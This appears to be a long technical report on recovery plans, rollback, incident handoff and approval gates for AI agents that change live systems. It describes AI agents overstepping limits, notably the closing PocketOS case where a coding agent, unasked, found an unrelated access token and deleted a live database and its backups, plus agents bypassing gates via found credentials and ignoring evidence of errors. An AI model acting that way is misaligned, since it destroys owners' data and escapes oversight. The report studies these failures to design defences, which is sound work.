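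Many tasks change both local files and remote services. An agent might correct customer records in a remote database and write a report of the corrections on its own machine. Restoring only the machine would remove the report but leave the corrections. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by taking snapshots of local files and running programs, and by recording a compensating action for each remote change it supports. For a database, it saves the original rows in the same transaction that changes them, so the change can't happen without the record. A rollback restores the local snapshot and runs the compensating actions in reverse order. Planarian added 1% to 3% to completion time in system and database administration tasks, which suggests that speed is not a good reason to do without such records.

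Another system also reverses changes automatically but leaves less time for harm to build up. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes a controller that saves the state of a cluster before an agent's change, watches the service for some seconds, and reverses the change if the service gets worse. The agent receives the reason for the reversal before its next step. *Always-On Agents* surveyed 435 works and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback.

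### Restoring the agent along with its files

If a rollback restores only the files, the agent's conversation still describes changes that no longer exist. AgentRewind, the checkpoint system for an agent's working folder, therefore restores the conversation and the files to the same moment. It then adds a note about what went wrong in the abandoned attempt.

Zhuang and colleagues tested the combination on 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4:

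| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewind | 62.2% |
| Rewind of conversation and files, with a note | 87.8% |
| Without restoring the conversation | 65.9% |
| Without the note | 51.2% |
| Without restoring the files | 43.9% |

Rewinding only the conversation was worse than not rewinding at all, presumably because the agent carried on as though its files were untouched when they still contained the abandoned changes. The note matters because an agent restored to an earlier state is likely to make the same choice again. In a study of 95 failed runs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

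One of Zhuang and colleagues' cases shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. An agent had repaired a software library and then ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote six deliberately damaged test files. An agent that carried on from there made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. Restarting from the beginning recovered the files but lost the repairs, and all 26 restarts failed. AgentRewind went back to the moment before the program ran, kept the repairs, and ran the program again with the right setting.

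These tasks gave agents more help than they would get on a live system, because a checker described the first unmet requirement after each submission. They also took place in a controlled folder. If an agent has paid a supplier during the abandoned attempt, rewinding its conversation erases its memory of the payment but does not reverse the payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a demonstration of double payment in existing checkpoint systems. The restored agent may also word its request slightly differently, so that the supplier treats it as a new one. The rollback should therefore leave the log of outside effects, including their idempotency keys, unchanged.

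### Other people's later writes

At 10:30 the shop discovers that the 10:00 migration has been damaging order records. The shop has taken 200 orders a minute since the migration, so restoring the 10:00 snapshot erases 6,000 orders. The rollback has succeeded only in the sense that the restored database exactly matches its prior state. GitHub faced a similar problem in 2018, when two data centres each held writes that the other lacked.

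Waghmare and Sufi tested on a small scale what different undo methods do to later writes. In each file test, software saved a text file, an agent's edit changed it, and in some cases another edit followed. They then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit. One restored the saved file regardless. A *guard* restored it only if nobody had touched the file since the agent's edit. A *three-way merge* compared the saved file, the agent's version and the current version to work out which changes belonged to whom. Each result was the same for all four test files:

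| Later edit | Restore the saved file | Guard | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restored the original | Restored the original | Restored the original |
| To a separate paragraph | Erased the later edit | Left the file for a person | Removed the agent's edit and kept the later one |
| To the same line | Erased the later edit | Left the file for a person | Left the file for a person |

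The merge works best, but it compares only text. If the agent wrongly changed a returns period from 30 days to 14, and a colleague then added "customers have two weeks" in another paragraph, the merge would restore the 30 days but keep the colleague's sentence, so someone still has to read the result.

Undoing a change in Git can also lose later work, even though Git keeps every saved version. The usual command for undoing the last saved version moves the project back by one version. In the tests, a contributor had saved a new version after the agent's, so the command removed the contributor's version from the project's current history and left the agent's mistake in place, though the contributor's file was still on the disk. A guard that first checked whether the agent's version was still the newest did not run the command, which preserved the later work.

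The tests on SQLite, a small database program, show how a rollback check can miss the loss of another user's data. An agent created a table, and another user added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact earlier state but also erased the row. Comparing the database with the recorded prior state would have revealed no difference. A rollback check should therefore also count the later writes that should have survived.

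A *conditional update* worked better for changes to existing rows. Suppose the agent changes a coat's price from £100 to £10. The rollback sets the price back to £100 only if it is still £10. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, conditional updates reversed the agent's change and preserved later edits to other rows. If someone had since changed the same row, the update kept the newer value.

These were a few cases chosen to expose particular problems, so they can't show how often rollbacks lose data in practice. The experiments also made changes one after another. A shop that takes more than three orders a second could receive a new order between the guard's check and the restore, so it would have to lock the affected records or run the check and the restore in a single database transaction.

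Even a conditional update doesn't undo the consequences of the mistake. If 40 customers bought the coat at £10, correcting the price doesn't settle whether the shop should honour those orders. To find the orders, the shop needs to know who used the wrong price as well as who changed it. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) proposes recording everything that each agent reads and writes, mainly to prevent conflicts between agents working in parallel. In its example, one coding agent removes a field that another agent's code still uses. Both agents finish successfully, and the fault appears only when someone tests the combined program. After a rollback, the same record could help people find work that relied on the change.

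For the migration, the shop could use a variant of Brown and Patterson's rewind, repair and replay. It would pause new orders and take a second snapshot at 10:30, because restoring the first one is itself a consequential action and the damaged database holds the only copy of the 6,000 orders. It would then load the 10:00 snapshot into a separate database, convert those orders to the old layout, and add them. Using the original order numbers as keys would let an interrupted copy start again without creating duplicates. The shop should do this without charging cards or sending confirmations again. Some orders may be too damaged to convert automatically, and the database engineer will need both snapshots to repair them.

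## The person who takes over

Some orders that the migration damaged need repair by hand, so the shop passes them to the database engineer, the handoff owner in its recovery plan. Firefighters worked out how to hand over work like this in 1968, when they created the Incident Command System, a set of roles and procedures for fighting wildfires. Technology companies later adapted it for computer failures.

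### Roles during an incident

Google's *Incident Response* describes three main roles. The *incident commander* coordinates the response and assigns the work. The *operations lead* changes the system to limit the damage or repair the fault. The *communications lead* keeps colleagues and customers informed. The commander keeps any role that nobody else has taken, so one person may fill all three in a small incident.

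Google's *Managing Incidents* uses an invented outage to show why these roles are needed. Mary, the engineer on call, is searching for the fault when her colleague Malcolm releases a change without telling her. The servers restart with his change and crash. Under Google's rule, only the operations team should modify the system during an incident. An agent that kept trying repairs after a person had taken over would repeat Malcolm's mistake, probably much faster. Once the database engineer takes charge, the gate should block any further changes by the agent unless the engineer asks for them.

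### When a handover is complete

At Google, an incident commander going off duty asks the replacement, "You're now the incident commander, okay?" and stays on the call until the replacement firmly accepts. Everyone else working on the incident then learns who is in charge.

PagerDuty's *Incident Commander*, a guide from a company that makes software for alerting on-call staff, applies a similar rule to individual tasks. The commander assigns each task to a named person, tells them how many minutes they have, and waits for them to confirm they understand. The guide forbids requests that begin "Can someone..." because everyone on the call may assume somebody else will respond.

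An agent that posts "migration failing, please help" in a team channel hasn't asked anyone in particular to take over. Even if it sends an alert to one engineer's phone, the engineer may not see it. At GitLab, acknowledging an alert implies that the responder is working on it, and GitLab's *Incident Roles* also asks responders to post a note that they are joining the incident call. The agent should likewise treat the handover as incomplete until the engineer replies, and call a deputy if no reply comes within a few minutes.

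The shop should ask the engineer to confirm twice. Before the migration, the engineer confirms that they have read the plan and will be available. If the trigger fires, they confirm that they are taking over. The second confirmation is needed because someone who agreed at 9:30 may be on a train without a signal at 10:03.

### What the owner needs

The plan must name a person who is on duty when the agent acts, because a mailbox can't accept a handover. In 2017, a faulty release for Google Home, a voice-controlled speaker, reached every device on a Saturday, when the developers were not readily available. Users lost half their requests that weekend, and the problem lasted until Sunday afternoon. Developers helped in their free time, but Google concluded that it should have released the software during business hours or paid people to be on call. Agents can work at any hour, so the gate should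 check the on-call schedule and postpone a consequential action if nobody is on duty.

The owner also needs authority and working credentials, which even a senior person may lack. In Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for running cloud systems, even the owner of a cloud subscription can get a blank error message if they have the wrong role within the agent. Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions* recommends giving first responders a role that can request actions but not approve them, so an engineer woken by an alert may be unable to authorise the repair. The shop's engineer should test their access before the migration starts. If only an outside company can restore the data, as when a cloud provider recovered the data of the software company PocketOS, the plan also needs that company's emergency contact.

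How much the owner must know about the system depends on the role. PagerDuty says that even an intern can be an incident commander, because commanders leave repairs to experts. The shop's engineer may have to make the repair alone, so they need the skills of a subject matter expert, whom PagerDuty's *Different Roles* describes as someone who can diagnose common problems with a service and fix them quickly. For a large migration, the shop could name both an expert and a commander.

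PagerDuty requires a deputy to be as qualified as the commander, so that either can lead. The engineer's manager would therefore be a poor deputy if they had never restored a database.

### What the agent must pass on

Google's commanders keep a shared document that newcomers read to catch up. Someone in a planning role also tracks how the system has departed from normal, so that staff can reverse temporary changes later. PagerDuty's experts give short reports on the condition of their service, the actions it needs, and the help they need to carry them out. An agent's handoff record should contain all of this. For the shop at 10:31, it might read:

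| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actions taken | Changed the order table at 10:00; paused new orders at 10:30 |
| State now | 6,000 orders since 10:00, an unknown number damaged |
| Already tried | Restarted the checkout program at 10:20; damage continued |
| Still running | The program that e-mails order confirmations |
| Copies | Snapshots from 10:00 and 10:30, with locations and restore commands |
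| Help needed | A person to repair orders that software can't convert |

The entry for what is still running is easy to forget. If the engineer re-enters the orders while the e-mail program is still running, thousands of customers may receive a second confirmation.

The agent's account may also be wrong, as it was when Gemini CLI moved files into a folder that didn't exist. The record should therefore link each action to the tool's original output. AWS keeps a journal of its operations agent's reasoning and actions, and says the agent can't alter recorded entries. The owner can check the agent's summary against a journal like this, but the journal is too long to replace the summary. In one outage at Google, the responders' chat log alone reached 26,000 words.

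### How much an owner can prevent

That outage stopped customers in Europe from creating new clusters on Google's Kubernetes service. An alert reached the engineer on call at 6:41 a.m. Pacific time. The engineer confirmed that the fault was affecting customers and declared an incident at 7:06. A developer joined after 8:22, and the errors stopped by 12:11. Google says the outage lasted 6 hours and 40 minutes. If that and the end time are right, the fault began more than an hour before the first alert.

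These people were trained and followed a documented procedure, but they still took 25 minutes to declare an incident. The shop receives 5,000 orders in that time, and an agent can delete a database in seconds. Even the GitLab engineer who stopped the mistaken deletion almost at once was too late to save the database, and a handoff owner has to read an alert before acting.

After a harmful action, the owner can still limit further losses by stopping programs from writing to a damaged database, protecting the remaining copies and warning customers. Preventing the first loss requires a gate that blocks the action or a delay before it takes effect. A *soft delete*, for example, erases data only after a waiting period, during which the owner can cancel. Without a delay or a usable copy, even an excellent engineer may be unable to restore the data.

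### What the agent does while it waits

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes six ways for a gate to interrupt an agent. The gate can pause the agent, escalate to a person, narrow what the agent may do, change an action's details, defer the action until some condition holds, or roll back an effect. Tallam has tested the core decision software but not the whole system with working agents.

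Stopping halfway can be worse than finishing or going back, even though a pause seems safest. Suppose the migration moves old orders to a new table in batches and deletes each batch from the old table. If the agent stops in the middle, neither the old program nor the new one can find every order. If the agent has also locked the database against new orders, a 25-minute wait blocks 5,000 new orders.

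The plan should list safe stopping points. If the agent copies each batch and keeps the old table until the end, it can stop after any batch and the old program will still work. Before it waits, it should finish or reverse the current batch and release its lock. While it waits, it can collect logs and update the handoff record, neither of which changes anything in the shop.

The plan also needs an instruction for when nobody answers. Google recommends *generic mitigations*, simple actions that reduce harm before anyone knows the cause, such as reversing a recent release or sending traffic away from a failing region. These can also cause disruption, so the shop should choose one in advance. If neither the engineer nor the deputy accepts within ten minutes, the agent might close the checkout page and keep calling. The agent should never treat silence as approval for an irreversible action.

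### How AWS and Microsoft divide the work

Commercial operations agents now propose repairs and carry them out once a person approves them, at least in some settings. AWS Ops Agent, formerly AWS DevOps Agent, investigates faults in cloud systems. In June 2026, it could open support tickets but not change a customer's systems. According to AWS's *What's new*, AWS added the ability to make such changes on 25 August, turned off by default.

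The agent now proposes an exact operation, its target and the steps for rolling it back, and AWS says nothing runs until a person approves. According to its *Document history*, AWS added instructions on 2 December for running a repair plan one stage at a time, completing manual steps and stopping partway.

In *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, Takayama (2026) tested the feature on two deliberate faults. In the first, Takayama removed a firewall rule that let a program reach its database. The agent planned to restore the rule, but AWS's software blocked the repair because the operation wasn't on its list of supported actions. In the second, the agent asked to add a missing network route, Takayama approved the change, and the service recovered. A handoff owner is therefore needed even when the agent's diagnosis is right, because the agent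 may be unable to carry out its own repair.

AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only the approved operation and resources. The agent refuses to delete resources even with approval, so a person must do that with their own credentials. Azure SRE Agent also refuses delete commands, according to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, but the two products differ in other ways:

| | AWS Ops Agent | Azure SRE Agent |
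|---|---|---|
| Proposes a repair | Agent | Agent |
| Approves a change to infrastructure | A person, every time | An administrator in Review mode; nobody in Autonomous mode |
| Makes the change | Agent, with credentials for that operation only | Agent, with its own permissions or an administrator's |
| Deletes resources | A person | A person |

In October 2025, Microsoft said that, by default, its agent never changed Azure resources without explicit human approval. Microsoft's *Run modes* still calls Review the default, but incident response plans now default to Autonomous mode. Microsoft recommends Review for incidents on live systems, so customers have to change the setting to follow that advice.

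Review mode also asks for an administrator's approval only when the agent wants to change Azure infrastructure, for example by restarting a program, which is often harmless. Unless the customer adds separate controls, the agent can send e-mails without approval, even though they can't be taken back.

In one of Microsoft's examples, an alert goes off at 3:47 a.m. because a program is running out of memory. The agent acknowledges the alert, investigates, and posts a proposed restart with buttons to approve or deny it. Microsoft says the agent handles everything "while you sleep", but somebody has to be awake to press the button. Paging systems generally stop calling people once someone acknowledges an alert, so the agent's acknowledgement could leave the engineer asleep. Only a person should be able to acknowledge an alert that needs a person's decision.

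### Lost skill, habit and blame

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work leaves people with the rare emergencies while taking away the practice that prepares them. If agents run every migration for a year, the shop's engineer may not load a snapshot that whole year. Google warns that skill in managing incidents "atrophies quickly" without constant use. This warning is based on the experience of one company's engineers, not on measurement, but it supports Bainbridge's argument.

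Google also argues that automating parts of the response frees on-call staff to solve problems. This is persuasive for chores such as working out which customers an outage affects, but less so for repairs, because people learn how a system fails partly by repairing it. Deliberate practice is a better way to keep those skills. Google's staff use the incident roles for ordinary changes and act out incidents that colleagues have already solved. PagerDuty's trainee commanders shadow an experienced one for at least a week, then lead for at least another week with that person ready to step in. The shop could have its engineer run one migration in ten by hand and lead every restore drill, though this would use up some of the time the agent saves.

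Owners may also approve by habit. Waghmare and Sufi's gate required approval more than once per harmless run on average, and a person who answered that many requests would soon expect every one to be safe. Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then let it act alone on the kinds they consistently approve. But a person who approves everything without reading produces the same record as one who checks carefully and finds nothing wrong.

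Even careful checking may not reveal a rare fault in four weeks. If the agent proposes ten restarts a day and one in 1,000 is harmful, there is a 76% chance that all 280 proposals will be safe. The shop could occasionally insert harmless test proposals that the owner ought to refuse, and count how many they catch.

A named owner can also take the blame for a decision they barely controlled. AWS's logs link every approval to the person who gave it, and Azure SRE Agent reports the name of any administrator who lends it permissions. These records help investigators, but they can make an approval look more considered than it was. An engineer who is woken at 3:47 and shown a short diagnosis with two buttons has little chance of finding an error in the diagnosis.

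When an executive interrupts an incident call to overrule the commander, PagerDuty's rule is that the commander asks, "Do you wish to take command?" An executive who declines must stop interfering. Handoff owners likewise need control over what they are responsible for. The shop's engineer should be able to reject the plan before the migration, demand changes to it, and stop the agent without anyone else's permission. If only the engineer's manager can do these things, the plan should name the manager as the person responsible for the decision and the engineer as the person who makes the repair.

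## Making the plan a condition for acting

The engineer's right to reject a plan has little effect if the agent can start the migration without a plan. The gate must block every consequential action until the plan is complete and the engineer has accepted it.

### The gate, step by step

For the shop's migration, the gate could work like this:

1. The agent submits the exact command together with the recovery plan.
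2. The gate checks whether the agent may make this kind of change at all, and classifies the action by what undoing it would take. If the shop's policy forbids the change, the gate refuses here.
3. The gate checks each field against a live system. The snapshot must cover everything the command changes. The monitoring system must have a current reading of the failure rate. The trigger must be at least as strict as the shop's own limit and must name a response. The on-call schedule must show the engineer on duty, and the engineer must have accepted.
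4. A separate service takes the snapshot, and the gate confirms that it exists, is complete and is about the expected size.
5. The gate allows, refuses or escalates the action, and records the decision along with the snapshot's identifier.
6. If the gate allows the action, it runs the command, or issues a credential that works only for that command, and records the result.

*Revoco*, an open-source control program for agents, follows a similar order. It checks policy before it takes a snapshot, so that it doesn't copy live data for a request it will refuse. It records refusals as well as successes, so that repeated attempts at a forbidden action don't go unnoticed. After the action, it links the undo to the real result, because a plan written beforehand can't include details such as the payment number that the bank returns.

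The gate should refuse an action when the agent can fix the problem. For example, if the snapshot is missing, the agent can arrange one and try again. When the agent can't fix the problem, such as when nobody can undo the action, the gate should escalate to a person, who decides whether to go ahead.

An approval should cover only the exact command and should expire. If the agent edits its migration script after approval, it has to start again from the first step. If it waits until 10:40 to run the original script, the 10:00 snapshot will be missing 8,000 orders. The system also needs a rule for what happens when the gate fails. Tallam's design is "fail-closed": an action goes ahead only if every part of the system that enforces the decision confirms it. The drawback is that a broken gate stops every agent that needs its approval.

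### Why the gate must control the credentials

If the agent can read a settings file that contains the database password, it can run the migration from the command line without going through the gate. An agent with no bad intentions might do this if it finds the password while fixing an error and using it is the quickest way to finish. The gate should therefore hold the password itself, or obtain a short-lived credential for each action it allows.

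*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, similarly recommends "just-in-time" credentials for high-impact actions and a central decision on every request. In one of its examples, a customer-support agent relies on permissions that the software checked only at start-up. An attacker who later takes over a scheduling component can use the old permissions to reach account-management functions.

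A credential can also set limits for a particular job. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, describes a payroll agent built by Terminal 3. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow. The shop's agent could likewise receive a credential that lets it change one table between 10:00 and 10:15 and do nothing else.

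A model will probably follow a prompt instruction such as "never change the database without a recovery plan" most of the time, but the instruction can't block a tool call that violates it. IMDA warns that such instructions may be bypassed or "forgotten", and recommends enforcing human approval through the surrounding system where possible.

Agents don't reliably act on information they already have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, evidence against the agent's error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An AI model labelled the runs, and because all of them had failed, these figures don't show how often agents ignore warnings in general. An instruction to write a plan is still worth including, because an agent that knows about the requirement can prepare the plan before the gate blocks its action.

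### GuardedAct's simulated trial

GuardedAct, a gate for AI models that repair failing online services, tries out each repair on a simulated copy before allowing it. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, describe four phases:

1. GuardedAct collects a diagnosis of the fault, a map of which services depend on which, and recent measurements.
2. A language model proposes a ranked list of repairs. It can choose from only five kinds: restarting a service, draining it of work, shifting its traffic elsewhere, limiting requests, and restoring an earlier configuration.
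3. A simulation replays the last five minutes of measurements on simple stand-ins for the services, applies the repair, and follows its effects for 60 simulated seconds.
4. GuardedAct scores the repair and either runs it or sends it to a person.

The simulation estimates the *blast radius*, the set of systems and people that a faulty action can affect, as a single number:

B = sum of *w* × *p* over all services within three links of the target

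Here *w* is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p* is the fraction of the simulated minute that the service spends in trouble. A service is in trouble if its error rate rises by more than five percentage points or its slow responses take over 50% longer. The *rollback confidence* is then:

RC = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − *r*)

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the same incident. The value *r* represents how easily someone can undo that kind of repair, from 0.90 for restoring a configuration to 0.10 for a restart. Cai and colleagues set these values using 30 human-labelled past recoveries. By default, GuardedAct runs a repair if its RC is at least 0.6.

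Suppose the model proposes restarting the shop's checkout program. That program has a traffic weight of 0.8 and is in trouble for 15 of the 60 seconds, which contributes 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. The payment program has a weight of 0.5 and is in trouble for 12 seconds, which adds 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10. The blast radius, B, is therefore 0.30. If the worst proposal has a blast radius of 0.60, the restart, with an *r* of 0.9, scores 1 − (0.30 / 0.60) × 0.9 = 0.55 and goes to a person. Limiting requests has the same blast radius but an *r* of 0.45, so it would score 0.775 and run automatically.

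The formula has a serious weakness, because it lets an irreversible action pass if its blast radius is no more than 40% of the worst one proposed. For example, if B/Bmax is 0.2 and *r* is 0, the score is 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, which is above the 0.6 threshold. Deleting the shop's old invoices would hardly slow any service, so it would score close to 1. None of GuardedAct's five repairs deletes data, so the tests couldn't expose this weakness. A gate that allowed deletions would need a separate rule that sends every action with an *r* of 0 to a person.

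A repair's score also depends on what else the model proposes. If the model adds a reckless option with a blast radius of 1.20, the restart's score rises from 0.55 to 0.775 and the restart runs without review, even though it is no safer. A fixed maximum would prevent this.

Cai and colleagues caused five kinds of fault in a test version of a social network, 100 times each, for 500 trials in total:

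| | Model acts directly | Five kinds of repair, no simulation | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services damaged by the repair | 25.6% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Rollbacks that succeeded when needed | 55% | 70% | 90% |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 35% |

GuardedAct reduced collateral damage from 25.6% to 5.2%. Limiting the model to a choice among the five kinds of repair achieved more than half of that reduction and is much simpler than building a simulation. The simulation added about eight seconds per action.

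Raising the threshold makes the gate safer but sends more work to people:

| Threshold | Trials that recovered | Harm rate | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 94% | 12% | 5% |
| 0.55 | 90% | Under 4% | 28% |
| 0.70 | 82% | Under 4% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 65% | Under 2% | 80% |

The direction of this trade-off is more believable than the exact figures. When Cai and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.30, which lets nearly everything through, recovery rose to 94%, but when they removed this part of the gate entirely, recovery fell by 14 to 20 percentage points. It is hard to see how both results can be right. The average recovery time of 61 seconds leaves little time for a person to read and answer a request, so the trials probably didn't include realistic delays. The model was about as capable as GPT-4, far behind current ones. The simulation also can't correct a wrong diagnosis,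 so GuardedAct may still run a repair that looks harmless but targets the wrong service.

### What to do when no rollback exists

Sometimes the agent can't honestly fill in the prior state because nothing it could save would help it recover from the action. Before anyone considers approving such an action, the shop should check whether the agent can do the job more safely.

Soft deletion is usually safer than immediate erasure. For example, a system might hide 50,000 inactive customer accounts for 30 days before erasing them. Railway has switched to soft deletion. The gate has to check that the delay applies to the object being deleted. According to *Revoco*'s documentation, the same operation in Entra, Microsoft's directory of company accounts, leaves a deleted security group recoverable but permanently erases a distribution group. The agent also shouldn't have permission to end the waiting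 period early.

The gate can hold outgoing messages in a queue, as Atomix does. A 15-minute delay before e-mailing a discount code to 5,000 customers would give a person time to notice that the code takes off 80% instead of 8%. The agent could also send the first 50 e-mails and wait an hour. Nobody can recall those 50, but the shop would have 50 bad codes to honour or refuse instead of 5,000.

If neither method works, a person should decide. *Parallax* (2026), a design for controlling agents, takes a snapshot before any destructive change to the systems it controls, but calls for human approval of outside effects that can't be undone, such as sent e-mails. The approval request should make the risk obvious. IMDA advises keeping requests short and, for high-risk actions, requiring the approver to write a justification. Tencent's coding agent, one of IMDA's examples, explains complicated commands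 and their side effects in ordinary language. The shop's engineer should read "This will e-mail 5,000 customers and nobody can recall the messages" rather than forty lines of script.

Some actions should be off limits to the agent. Dayos, a company that automates office software, scored each kind of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check it. Its agent handles about 60% of requests alone, including password resets. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes and releases to live systems.

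### Emergencies

Suppose a faulty release makes every order fail at three in the morning, and the shop loses 200 orders a minute. If an agent stops to write a plan and wait for the engineer, the delay may do more harm than the plan could prevent.

But the shop can write most of the plan before the emergency. Returning to the previous checkout program always involves the same success signal, trigger and owner, so the shop can rehearse one standard plan and let the agent fill in the version number. The automatic checks are quick. With an eight-second delay, like GuardedAct's, the shop would lose about 27 orders.

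The shop needs an emergency route for repairs that nobody foresaw. A person or the monitoring system should open it, since an agent that can declare an emergency can avoid the gate whenever its task seems urgent. The route should allow only listed actions, close after an hour, and lead to a review the next day. It should exclude permanent deletion, which is rarely urgent. If an attacker has taken over an account, for example, the agent can disable it at once and leave any decision about deleting it until morning.

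### Boilerplate plans and self-written criteria

The shop can reject plans that contain only "restore from the latest backup" by requiring entries that software can look up: a snapshot's identifier, the name of a measurement, a number, and a person on the schedule.

*Revoco* uses the term "phantom rollback" for an undo plan that can't run. Its own developer wrote some by accident, after assuming that a database tool took the name of a table when it took the path to the database file. The developer found the mistake only when testing the software on tasks from another project. A check that every undo has the details it needs would catch such a plan before the agent acts.

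A complete plan can still fail to restore anything. *Revoco* therefore runs drills that make the real change to a disposable test object, undo it, and compare the object with its original state. If the latest drill failed or is too old, the software stops treating the action as reversible. This suggests that reusing a boilerplate plan isn't dangerous in itself, since a standard plan that someone tested last week is better than an original one that nobody has tried.

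To detect reviewers who approve out of habit, IMDA recommends tracking how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. Response time may be more revealing, since an engineer who approves a three-page plan in four seconds hasn't read it.

An agent could also write a plan that is specific, testable and far too lenient. The shop's own limits, which the agent may only tighten, guard against weak triggers. *L3M* (2026), a system for agents that extend themselves with new tools, applies the same one-way rule to reversibility. The software classifies each tool by its least reversible effect, so a tool that edits a file and sends an e-mail counts as irreversible. A tool's own declaration can make its class stricter but never more lenient, and the system won't start if any tool is declared more reversible than the software has determined.

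The agent shouldn't decide whether its action is consequential enough to need a plan. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval, and that agents have no way to override their constraints.

### Harmless steps that add up

A gate that checks each action separately can allow a series of actions that together do serious harm. If the shop's agent may issue £50 gift cards without approval, it could issue 400 of them, at a cost of £20,000. Tallam argues that ordinary access controls miss such cases because they evaluate each request separately. The gate therefore needs to keep track of earlier steps, as Waghmare and Sufi's session tracking does.

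*Revoco* sets a budget for irreversible actions. Each one uses up some of the budget, with riskier actions costing more, while fully reversible work is free. A successful undo returns some of the budget, and only a person can top it up. The developer tested this on a simulated fraud in which an agent attempted six bank transfers and the human approver accepted everything:

| Control | Transfers that went through |
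|---|---|
| Detecting a suspicious pattern | 4 of 6 |
| Budget of 1.5 | 2 of 6 |
| Budget of 0.8 | 1 of 6 |

The detector was slow because the pattern only appeared after several transfers. This is one scenario, written by the software's author, but the reasoning holds more widely. A budget limits the loss even when nobody recognises the problem. But each budget covers only one grant of authority, so a company that gives ten agents separate budgets also has to limit their total.

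### Rules for changes that people make

Change-control rules already require organisations to prepare for failed changes, though in less detail than the four fields. In the United States, many organisations follow SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. FedRAMP, the programme that sets security requirements for government cloud services, reproduces the relevant part on its page *Configuration Management (CM)*. Control CM-3 requires an organisation to review proposed changes, approve or reject them after considering their effects on security and privacy, and keep records. An optional addition, CM-3(1), comes closest to a gate because it requires automated mechanisms that block a change until the designated people have approved it. FedRAMP includes this addition only in Class D, the class with the most controls.

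CM-3 doesn't mention rollback, but another control, CM-2(3), requires organisations to keep earlier versions of a system's configuration "to support rollback". As with Terraform, restoring an old configuration doesn't bring back data.

The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms, under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), come closer to requiring a recovery plan. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), where Article 17 covers all changes to software, hardware, systems and security settings. A firm's procedures must include a record of the expected outcomes, and "fall-back procedures and responsibilities" for aborting a change or recovering from one that failed.

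| Part of the proposal | SP 800-53 | DORA standards, Article 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior state | Earlier configurations kept for rollback | Fall-back procedures, with no saved copy specified |
| Success signal | Check that affected security and privacy controls still work | Expected outcomes |
| Rollback trigger | None | Procedures for aborting a change, with no threshold |
| Handoff owner | None in CM-3 | Responsibilities for aborting and recovering |
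| No action before approval | CM-3(1), as an addition | Approval independent of those who request and make the change |

Article 17 also requires firms to keep the people who approve changes independent of those who request and carry them out. The European Commission says this is meant to avoid conflicts of interest. A bank would struggle to comply if the same agent wrote, approved and carried out a change. The article applies to changes in general and makes no exception for those that software proposes. For emergency changes, firms need procedures with adequate safeguards, and must document, reassess and approve the changes afterwards.

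### What guidance for agents adds

The new guidance for agents puts more emphasis on reversibility. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by possible impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also say that an uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a person, and that requests to delete logs should wait for human review. IMDA adds that software should deny an action by default when the approver is unreachable or no approval policy covers it. AWS advises setting a target recovery time for each kind of failure and testing recovery every quarter by deliberately causing failures.

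None of these documents requires a recovery plan with all four fields before each consequential action. The six agencies are more cautious and recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A shop that followed this advice wouldn't let an agent migrate its order database at all. The recovery plan is for organisations that have decided to use agents for riskier or more sensitive tasks.

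NIST is adapting its SP 800-53 controls for AI. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists versions for single agents and for groups of agents. The page was renamed in October 2026 after an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence". NIST's January 2026 outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, puts the volume on agents last in the planned order of release, with the series expected to be complete in 2027. Until then, organisations that follow SP 800-53 have to work out for themselves how CM-3 applies to an agent that can propose a hundred changes an hour.

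## Cases in which AI agents deleted data

AI agents deleted live databases belonging to PocketOS, DataTalks.Club and a customer of Replit. None of the agents was required to write a recovery plan first. All three owners got their data back, two of them from copies they didn't know existed. They have also published enough detail for readers to work out what a recovery plan would have contained and whether it would have helped.

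### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles, and it kept its database on the cloud host Railway. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, describes how the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the live database. Within nine seconds, the database and the backups stored with it had disappeared from PocketOS's account.

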